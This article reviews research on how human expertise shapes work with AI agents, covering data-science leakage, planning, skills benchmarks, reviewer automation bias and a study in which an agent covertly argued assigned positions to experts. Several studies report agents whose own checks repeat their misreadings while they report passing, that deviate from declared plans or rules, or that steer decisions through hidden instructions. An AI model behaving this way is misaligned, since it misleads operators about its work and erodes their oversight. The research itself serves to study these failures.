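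The grades depended heavily on label leakage, which can be misleading, as an example with six imaginary employees shows. They spend 2, 4, 5, 12, 15 and 18 hours a week in meetings. Nobody knows who resigned, so the agent labels everyone under ten hours as a leaver and trains a model on the hours and those labels. The model learns a cutoff between 5 and 12 hours and matches all six labels, so the notebook reports 100% accuracy. Suppose the employees who actually resigned were those with 4 and 15 hours. The model finds one of them, misses the other and wrongly flags two people who stayed. It is right about three of the six employees, which is no better than tossing a coin.

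Deleting a combined "risk score" from the inputs doesn't help if the hours used to calculate it remain. One sound approach, which the graders accepted, is to use earlier weeks to predict a label built from a later week.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Full run with all example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Leakage, among trained models | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
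| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |

The novices' notebooks were about 15% more complete on average, and the experts' were somewhat more valid. The groups differed most in understanding, which the researchers measured by asking participants what model they had built, what served as a proxy for leaving, which columns the model used, whether the data had included a real label, and whether there was leakage. Four of seven experts could explain which columns their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

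None of these results is firm with only 20 participants. The validity score had a maximum of eight points, so a gap of nine percentage points is less than one point per notebook. If one more expert had let the leak through, experts would have had the worse record, with five of six missing it against seven of nine in the other group. The gap in understanding is larger, but the experts' scores varied so much that, by a standard test, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten between groups that didn't differ. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Their participants all came from one company. Only one of the eight experts distrusted AI, so the effects of expertise and trust are hard to separate.

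However, the experts' scores varied widely. Some were the best in the study, while three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. The low scorers had left nearly everything to the agent. One senior data scientist with over ten years in the role divided the work among three subagents, chose not to look at what they were doing, and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he told the researchers. Another data scientist understood his notebook completely but had finished only an eighth of it. Two designers received full marks for completeness but could not answer any of the questions about their notebooks.

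Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed that they knew about the leakage or had deliberately avoided it. Expertise therefore seems to have been necessary for catching this error, but most of the experts who trained a model still missed it.

Afterward the participants had 30 minutes for two exercises without AI. They edited a flawed plan for the analysis of Copilot use, then wrote a critique of a flawed notebook. The researchers had planted eight defects. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis had excluded everyone who didn't use Copilot, and 12 noticed that it relied on a single measure of adoption. Nobody, including the eight experts, noticed that the write-up didn't report the near-zero correlations or that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text. They missed these defects even though they had no agent to distract them and no work of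 their own to finish.

The format of the work also seems to have mattered. Twelve people objected to the missing non-users when they read the plan, but only five did when they read the notebook. Some may have felt they had already made the point, but the problem was probably easier to see in a short plan than among pages of code and charts.

### When AI helped the less skilled most

Economists who studied earlier AI tools often found that less skilled workers benefited more than experts. The best-known result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. On average, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and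 lost a little quality. In a working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%.

Economists call this leveling, because the gap between strong and weak workers narrows. In this case, it probably happened because the assistant, which had learned from conversations handled by the company's most successful staff, could pass on their methods to people who hadn't learned them yet. The best staff had little to gain from suggestions based on their own habits.

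An experiment with management consultants, first circulated in 2023, found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers in more varied work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues chose 18 consulting tasks that they judged to be within the model's competence. Consultants whose performance had been below average improved by 43% with AI, and those above average by 17%. With those gains, two hypothetical consultants who scored 4 and 6 out of 10 would rise to about 5.7 and 7.0, narrowing the gap between them from 2 points to about 1.3.

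The researchers also set a task that looked similar but was beyond the model's abilities. Consultants with AI were less likely to answer it correctly than consultants without it. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, which people can't easily see while working.

In a Kenyan experiment, AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 business owners an advice tool that ran GPT-4 over WhatsApp, while the others got ordinary business-training guides. The tool had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing above the median gained about 15%, while those below it did about 8% worse than similar owners without the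 tool.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions for the average owner, but they used it differently. Weaker performers were more likely to cut prices or spend on advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger performers chose changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes in an article from Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access".

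That explanation deserves some caution. In an earlier draft, Otis, Clarke and colleagues attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking for help with harder tasks, but they later dropped this account. Random assignment supports the finding that the tool affected the two groups differently, but the reasons come from exploratory analysis of the chats and surveys. Past profits are also an imperfect measure of expertise, because an owner with more cash can afford a generator whether or not they have good judgment.

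These experiments used early models, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for late 2026. Leveling still appears in newer work, though. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in customer service on Alibaba's shopping platform, where customer ratings rose most for staff who had been in the lowest fifth and fell for those in the highest. The slight loss of quality among top workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data may therefore have been a real effect.

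### Gaps and gains are different things

Part of the dispute arises because the studies measure different things. The support, consulting and Kenyan studies compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, so they can measure whether AI widened or narrowed a gap. Everyone in Anthropic's data has the agent, so that study shows that a gap remains but not how large it would have been without the agent.

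Someone who can't program would rarely finish a coding task alone, so a 15% rate of verified success with an agent could be a larger improvement than a professional engineer gets from it. An agent can therefore narrow the gap between novices and experts while leaving experts well ahead, so evidence of a narrower gap and evidence of an expert advantage don't contradict each other.

A simple calculation shows how success rates depend on the accuracy of the language model. Suppose an expert working alone gets 90% of tasks right and a novice 40%. When they use the language model, the novice accepts all its answers. The expert accepts 95% of its correct answers, rejects 90% of its wrong ones, and redoes the rejected tasks, again with 90% success.

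| | Expert | Novice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Model right 90% of the time | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| Model right 30% of the time | 87% | 30% | 57 points |

The people and their habits are the same in all three rows. The gap between novice and expert nearly closes with a good model and grows with a bad one, because the novice adopts errors that the expert mostly rejects. In this example, the gap grows only if the model is right less than about 38% of the time, slightly less often than the novice working alone. That condition is fairly demanding, which suggests that AI will usually narrow differences in success on tasks that novices couldn't do before, even where experts remain much better.

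In this model, the expert's advantage depends on rejecting some of the language model's output. If the expert accepted everything, as the novice does, both would succeed exactly as often as the language model does.

### Difficulty, time and the freedom to delegate

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, offers a way to sort the conflicting findings. AI helped weaker users most when it carried expertise they lacked or when its output was reliably good. It widened gaps or did harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. This pattern fits the studies well, but it was drawn up after their results were known, so it needs testing against cases that could contradict it.

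The consulting experiment comes closest to testing the effect of difficulty, because it gave consultants some tasks within the model's abilities and some beyond them. AI improved their performance on the first kind and worsened it on the second. But harm to the group as a whole doesn't show that weaker consultants were harmed more, so the experiment supports only half of the explanation.

The attrition task is a harder test because the agent's default answer was wrong, so anyone who accepted it would fail. The explanation therefore predicts a large expert advantage. Experts did understand their work better, but four of the six who trained a model had the same leak as the novices. In terms of the table above, experts rejected far fewer than 90% of the wrong answers. Expertise does little to improve results on a difficult task if most experts also miss the error.

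An expert's advantage may not show when time is limited. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students on a data-science course with access to Google's Gemini. In exercises of about 15 minutes, students with more technical experience did better than novices when working without AI, but not significantly better when both groups had it. Over the rest of the course, with assignments due every two weeks and AI available throughout, technical experience again predicted higher grades, but familiarity with language models did not.

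One interpretation is that AI helps novices produce something quickly, while experts need time to improve on it. The attrition study fits this, since the experts who checked most carefully often ran out of time. But in a group this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the gap had closed. Every student could use AI for the longer assignments, so we can't tell whether AI widened or narrowed the gap on those. The assignments also used different data and came after a 90-minute demonstration of how to use the assistant.

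Time can't explain the wider pattern. The gap grew among the Kenyan owners, who had more than two months to consider their advice, and shrank among the support staff, who used their assistant in the ordinary course of their jobs. A deadline seems to affect mostly whether experts finish, and a study that grades only completeness will then make them look worse than novices.

Letting people choose how much to rely on AI doesn't by itself widen the gap between strong and weak workers either. Alibaba's support staff decided when and how to use their assistant, just as the Kenyan business owners decided which advice to follow, yet the weakest staff still gained most. The results probably differ because a support worker chooses whether to use a suggested reply to a familiar kind of question, while a business owner has to pick a strategy and may not learn for weeks whether it was a mistake.

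This freedom may matter more for agents than for those earlier tools, because the operator can hand over the whole job. Among Ma and colleagues' participants, those who stayed more involved understood the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but ended up with less complete notebooks (−0.59). Participants also predicted their own involvement poorly. Seven of the 12 novices were less hands-on than they had said beforehand, and none were more so. The experts erred in both directions, with five of the eight doing more than they had predicted.

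That last result may make the experts look better than they usually are, because they knew that researchers were watching and the data set was new to them. One data scientist who had guided the agent closely during the study said that in his daily work "we just look at the summaries and markdowns".

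## Whether plans, decomposition and written guidance prevent errors

Practitioners claim that an expert can prevent many errors before the agent starts work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced developers do this in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 developers direct agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose themselves, and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

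### How experienced developers direct agents

Eleven of the 13 developers had design decisions to make, and all eleven kept control of them. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan he or a colleague had written. Two plans had about 70 steps, but the developers who used them never had the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all participants was 1.8 steps per prompt.

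One developer wanted to let users of an annotation tool score each annotation from 1 to 4. In his prompt, he described what should happen on screen, named the functions to change and told the agent which panel to ignore. He then divided the work into three steps: adding a score to the data, making the number keys work, and drawing the score. He ended by telling the agent to "do just step 1 now".

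Developers checked the code more closely when they knew the field well. The nine who used the agent in their own field reviewed every change. Three working outside their field didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program, and two refused software packages that the agent proposed installing. The phrase "they control" fits these three less well than the other nine.

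The surveyed developers preferred to keep complex tasks and work that needs business or domain knowledge for themselves. Twenty-eight said agents were good at following a well-defined plan, and two disagreed. Only 3 said agents were good at complex tasks, while 16 disagreed, and for work that needs business or domain knowledge, 2 were in favor and 15 against. On high-level planning, 13 were in favor and 23 against, and some of those in favor wanted an agent to argue ideas with more than one to write the plan. Nobody said an agent could replace human decision-making.

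These reports come from people who like the tools. Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% of those invited replied. Nobody graded the software. One developer said of a large migration, finished in three days instead of two weeks, that he didn't think his team had "caught a single bug". That could mean there were no bugs or that nobody found them. The study didn't compare these developers with others who made bigger requests, so it can't show that small steps made the work more reliable. A single observed session also can't show whether the habits last. Willison, for example, stopped reviewing every line.

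### Why planning might prevent errors

A specification keeps the agent from misreading the goal. Suppose a brief leaves five choices open, and the agent has an 80% chance of settling each one as the operator would want. It will get all five right about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If the operator settles three of them in advance, that rises to 64%. Specifying something the agent would have done anyway adds nothing, so the operator has to know which of the agent's defaults are likely to be wrong.

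Dividing a task into small parts lets the operator find an error before other work depends on it. If the agent makes a bad choice in step two of ten, an operator who checks each step has to redo one step, while one who checks only at the end may have to redo nine. But this works only if the error is visible in the part, and some errors, such as label leakage, produce no message. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) counted 590 errors that agents made while turning website designs into code. The agents fixed all 11 build errors and 30 of 33 syntax errors, which produce clear messages, but only one of six configuration errors, which don't.

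Giving an agent a known procedure narrows its search, but can narrow it too far. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as scheduling and routing. On one task, an agent without expert guidance searched 912 options and stopped with a 13.2% gap between its answer and the best possible one. With guidance, it first removed options that were clearly worse than others, leaving 184, and then solved the remaining problem in 8.4 seconds. On a task about planning cycle routes, the guided agent ran its solver for about a minute and then switched to a rule of thumb, and its result fell 18.6% short of what was achievable. The unguided agent let the solver run for 257 seconds and found the best answer.

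### One task, as a single request and in parts

An easy task from *ORAgentBench* shows the kind of error decomposition could catch. A workshop has five 3D printers and 20 customer orders, and the agent has to decide how many parts of each order to make on each printer to maximize profit. The brief requires the workshop to make a minimum share of every order, so an order of 40 parts with a 75% minimum needs at least 30.

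GPT-5.4 received all of this as a single request. It added a yes-or-no choice, y, about whether to accept each order. If x is the number of parts made, the brief requires

x ≥ 30

but the agent's version of the rule was equivalent to

x ≥ 30y, where y is 0 or 1

When y is 0, the workshop can satisfy the formula by making nothing. The agent's plan dropped three of the 20 orders. The agent's own checker accepted either zero parts or a quantity in the permitted range, so it passed the plan, but the benchmark's hidden checker rejected it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the rule as written and filled all 20 orders, for a profit of 11,688. The faulty plan showed a higher profit, 12,306, so an operator who compared only profits would have chosen it.

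Now suppose the operator splits the job into steps. The operator first asks for the rules in plain words, with no code. The agent writes that each accepted order must reach its minimum, and the operator can compare this with the brief, which doesn't mention accepting orders. The operator then asks for a table with a row for each order, showing its minimum and a blank space for the quantity made. The agent writes and runs the solver only after this, then fills in the table. An operator who missed the wording earlier can still notice the error, because three rows show a quantity of zero.

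The benchmark did not test this second version, which also takes extra time, and the experts who split up the attrition task ran out of time. Neither check requires the operator to know anything about optimization, only what the client asked for. The brief had stated the rule clearly, and GPT-5.4 had four general guides to building such models, so a good specification was not enough here.

### What expert-written guidance adds

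Researchers measure the effect of guidance by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a skill. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that the agent can open while it works. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, nearly all of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Skills based on human expertise raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models have already learned more of the usual software procedures.

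The skills could not contain answers to the tasks. But the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain is probably larger than an employer would see on ordinary work. Even with skills, the best combination failed about a third of the tasks.

In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether the way an expert writes guidance matters. They rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways, from broad principles to a detailed checklist. Two models attempted each task five times under each of six conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

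| Guidance | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original skill | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Broad principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with a worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Detailed checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the guidance scored 18 to 36 points higher than no guidance. The differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance, and with only 30 tasks the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 8 to 16 points. The expert's knowledge seems to matter more than whether it is presented as principles or as a checklist.

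In both experiments, somebody had already matched the skill to the task. *SkillCenter* (2026) reports that when software chose skills from a large library by keyword, they never did better than irrelevant skills of the same length. Giving the agent the one skill it needed was decisive, but only when the model lacked the knowledge in that skill.

Many developers keep a file in each project that describes the code and its conventions for agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that such files did not generally raise success rates but increased costs by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no detectable gain in correctness, though its study of three Python projects could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. These general notes may do so little because an agent can learn how the code is organized by reading it. Unusual, unwritten rules can't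 be learned that way, and Gloaguen does consider the files useful for non-standard practices.

The benefit also depends on the agent. Gupta and Chandwani removed an expert-written workflow from three of their website tasks and compared seven pairs of runs with and without it. On a five-point scale, the workflow raised scores by 0.87 points for OpenAI's Codex, 0.15 for Claude Code and 0.05 for Google's Gemini CLI. Codex improved most at checking its build, which it hardly did unless told to, while the other two already checked theirs.

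With two or three pairs per agent, these differences are only suggestive. The scale is also partly circular, because it measures how well the agent followed good practice, which the researchers defined using the same expert workflow. An agent that follows the workflow will score higher even if its website is no better. A more concrete sign that the guidance helped is that only two of the seven runs without it produced a site that could go online. The guidance also cut Claude Code's average cost per run from $6.45 to $3.75, because the agent spent less time backtracking.

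### When an agent checks its own reading

*ORAgentBench* tested Codex with GPT-5.4 on its 107 tasks without guidance, with four general guides, and with nine expert-written guides. To pass, a plan had to obey every mandatory rule and come close enough to the best known answer. The expert guides raised the share of hard tasks on which the plan obeyed the rules from 24% to 35%. But across all the tasks, twelve went from pass to fail and only eight from fail to pass.

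That doesn't show that the guides did harm, because a split at least as uneven as eight to twelve would turn up about half the time even if they had no effect. Each setting also had only one run, and results vary a lot between runs. Another agent, run three times with nothing changed, passed 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time. Still, an overall gain as large as the one in SkillsBench looks unlikely here. One reason may be that these guides teach general methods, such as how to plan routes, and the agent opened a specialized one on only 35 tasks.

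The researchers mainly caution that skills are effective "search controllers" but unreliable "semantic guarantees". Guidance can get an agent to try more approaches and keep a workable answer in reserve, but it can't ensure that the agent is solving the problem the client set. On one task, the guided agent reported that its plan had passed 516 checks, but the plan broke a limit on Tuesday's chicken production because the agent had left that limit out of both its model and its checks. The agent also reported a result better than the proven maximum, which should have been a warning.

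Unguided agents made this kind of mistake too. On a railway task, the unguided agent's checker accepted a timetable that broke the rules on stopping times for all 14 trains, while the guided agent got it right. The weakness is that the same agent interprets the rules and writes the test. Suppose an agent misreads a rule on 10% of tasks. If a check based on an independent reading of the brief misses one in five of these errors, wrong plans get through on 2% of tasks. A check that repeats the agent's misreading lets them through on the full 10% and reports each time that everything passed.

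The researchers therefore recommend independent tests of the rules. An operator can create these before seeing any code by listing a few results the client would never accept, such as an order with no parts. This requires knowledge of the client's business more than programming skill.

### Whether agents keep to the plan

Agents also have to follow a good plan for it to help. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models declare a plan and then passed it to an ordinary agent, which chooses one action at a time. They found that on three of four benchmarks, agents followed the declared steps in order in 22–45% of runs, though one model did so in only 12% of runs on coding tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six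 or seven.

These percentages are rough, because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. The program that compared plans with actions agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

Oota and colleagues then built software that enforces the plan by handing out its parts in the intended order. With DeepSeek-V4, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on coding tasks. These gains come from the method that scored best on each type of task, chosen in hindsight. When the model had to choose a method for each task itself, it reached 72% on the household tasks and about 42% on the coding tasks. Some of the gain to 92% is also due to extra attempts, because that method tries several plans and keeps the best result. A method that divides the task into subgoals, without trying several complete plans, reached 84% on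 the household tasks.

Developers who give the agent one step at a time are enforcing the plan by hand, which may be part of why they work that way. Approving a plan because it reads well is less useful. On the household tasks, a model's rating of a plan's quality barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (correlations between -0.18 and 0.18).

The content of the plan matters as well. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 attempts by four older or smaller models to fix real software problems under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. Agents did better with this plan than with none, and better still when reminded of it every five steps. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Adding a sensible-looking step near the start, such as running the existing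 tests first, could also lower success when it didn't fit the way the model usually worked. A plan that suits a human team may therefore need testing before an operator gives it to an agent.

Agents don't reliably follow standing instructions either. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 6,541 code changes by agents, from 268 public projects, with the written rules in those projects. Average compliance with the rules that a program could check was 59.8%, but few rules were near the average, because agents followed some every time and others never. An operator can therefore look at a few past changes to see which rules need an automatic check instead of another reminder.

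### Planning tools for non-experts

If much of an expert's contribution is a good specification, a tool might elicit one from someone who couldn't write it alone. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built such a tool for people who want a website. It breaks the project into a tree of small topics and asks about each in turn. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and the tool uses the answers to revise the remaining questions. At the end it writes a requirements document for a coding agent.

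The researchers scored each document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met. The widely quoted gain of 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the tool. The gain is only 19% over Gemini CLI, which scored 0.464 without asking any questions. The tool raised GPT-5's score from 0.503 to 0.670. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.618 with the tool, barely above the 0.597 that Claude Code achieved without asking any questions.

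Most of the non-expert users were simulated by a language model that answered from the full list of intended requirements, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see it. The only human test involved one person and ten projects. Zhou and colleagues describe the documents as expert-level, but no expert planned the same websites for comparison. Even the best average result left a third of the requirements unmet. The researchers also warn that the tool can build on an early misunderstanding, and say it is not meant for safety-critical work.

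A tool like this can find out what a user prefers, but the options it offers have to supply the expertise. In the attrition task, it could have included a question for the product manager about what should count as leaving. Unless it also included one about which columns the model was allowed to use, the leak could still have occurred whatever the manager answered.

So far, models have not been good at supplying that expertise in writing. In *SkillsBench*, three agents wrote their own skills before starting, and their pass rates fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below those of the same agents with no skills. This was partly because some agents never opened their skills or used up effort writing them, but some of the skills also contained confidently stated errors. Newer models have a similar problem. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol rewrote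 existing skills over 30 rounds without feedback on the results. Both models then did worse with either model's rewrites than with the originals. An expert who revises a procedure has usually seen where it failed, and models with that information might do better.

Strong models can improve on an expert's instructions as they work. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the models that gained most from feedback started from expert-written robot skills and added their own code where those skills were inadequate. Other models, including GPT-6 Astra, mostly recombined what the experts had provided, and only 4–7% of their code was new.

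## Whether experts notice the errors that remain

An agent given a good brief still makes some errors, which the operator then has to find. This is a detection task, like screening for a disease, and two rates measure how well the operator does it. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the operator flags.

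Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 outputs are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% catches 3 of them and lets 2 through. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same reviewer also flags 9.5 of the 95 good outputs on average. Of the 12.5 flags, 3 are right, or 24%. If e is the error rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

If a better model gets only 1 output in 100 wrong, and the share of errors the reviewer catches falls to 30%, about 1 flag in 34 (3%) is right, compared with 1 in 4 before. The table gives both cases per 1,000 outputs, along with two others.

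| | Old model | New model, same reviewer | New model, less attentive reviewer | New model, more reluctant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| Flags that are right | 24% | 6% | 3% | 23% |

Most of the drop from 24% to 3% happens because errors are rarer. Even if a reviewer stays just as attentive, only 6% of their flags are correct. Each false alarm requires a second look, so the reviewer learns that their doubts are usually mistaken and may sensibly demand stronger grounds before objecting. In the last column, where the reviewer does this, the flags are about as trustworthy as they were with the old model, but the reviewer misses seven errors in ten. A reviewer can therefore check less without suffering from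 the fatigue that Bainbridge describes and that appears in Anthropic's permission data. The finished work is still better than before, with 7 errors per thousand instead of 20, but the reviewer now removes 3 errors per thousand instead of 30.

People also stop watching for errors. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers interviewed 12 agent users. Ten watched their agents to catch errors, but 11 of the 12 turned to something else during a run, seven of them to their phones or social media.

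### Professionals and planted errors

To measure how often experts notice errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they plant the errors themselves. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist labeled each of the five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making the 5 too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark.

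When the first mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the first one, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. When the first mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

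The teachers corrected little under either label, which matters more than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, so on average the teachers removed only about half of that error, even though the checklist had exposed it. They removed even less of the generous error, between 36% and 40%. Some may have wanted to reward effort, but the result is still wrong if a reviewer knows about a mistake and corrects only half of it.

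It is less clear why the AI label made teachers more accepting of harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says she thinks people take strictness as a sign of competence. In the researchers' analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for much of the effect. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, and they generally rated the AI as less able than a colleague, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to its ability. Megalokonomou also told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that real grading is more complex than this single task and involves repeated use of AI. The teachers also had little at stake, since the only reward was a donation of half a euro to charity.

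In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave physicians written cases to diagnose and let them decide whether to consult GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six cases each. One group could see error-free suggestions, and the other could see suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those with the faulty advice reasoned significantly worse.

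Since both groups had AI, the trial can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the difference between the groups may be the benefit of good advice. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals did compare AI advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in that simulation correct AI advice greatly improved the professionals' decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

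Reviewers sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and so did no better on average with the predictions than without them. A reviewer who rejects good advice is raising false alarms, and urging that reviewer to be more skeptical will make the results worse.

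Some agent-written code gets no formal review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written changes that software projects accepted in May and June 2026, and 44% of them had no human reviewer on GitHub. If the other 56% all had a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, review would catch only about a third of the errors across all the changes. The true figure may be higher, since developers may have read the code before submitting it.

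### Experience and AI training

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped the radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
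|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. The more experienced radiologists did better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, that those with more training had far lower odds of being swayed by the AI (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

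Professional experience doesn't always help, however. Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label's effect didn't vary significantly with teaching experience. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' ranges overlap. In an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues, reported by the health technology site DHInsights, doctors who saw an AI's classification of each patient did not notice that a treatment was useless, even though patients recovered equally often without it. Lay people had previously missed the same pattern.

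Experience may help when it gives reviewers their own answer to compare with the machine's, which could explain why these results differ. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms forms an opinion on seeing the next one, whereas a teacher who glances at a checklist and a mark may adjust the mark without first forming one. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

Training in how AI works does not fully protect experts from its errors. All of the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program, and faulty advice still hurt their performance. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the program. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on earlier work, that training may also help people get more from good advice.

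*Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes two less encouraging studies. In the first, people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. In the second, people wrote essays on contested issues with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their opinions shifted toward the suggestions even when the researchers had warned them.

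### When both answers are defensible

Unlike the questions in all these trials, many of an analyst's decisions have no wrong answer. Experts are supposed to make those decisions themselves, and *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) tested whether they do.

The researchers recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analyzing data from a fictional farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to extend an advisory program to all its farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions and the options for each.

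| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those in the program |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By how much it produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the program | End it |

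For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Roughly speaking, an option's chance of being chosen rose 72 percentage points, from 14% when the agent argued against it to 86% when the agent argued for it.

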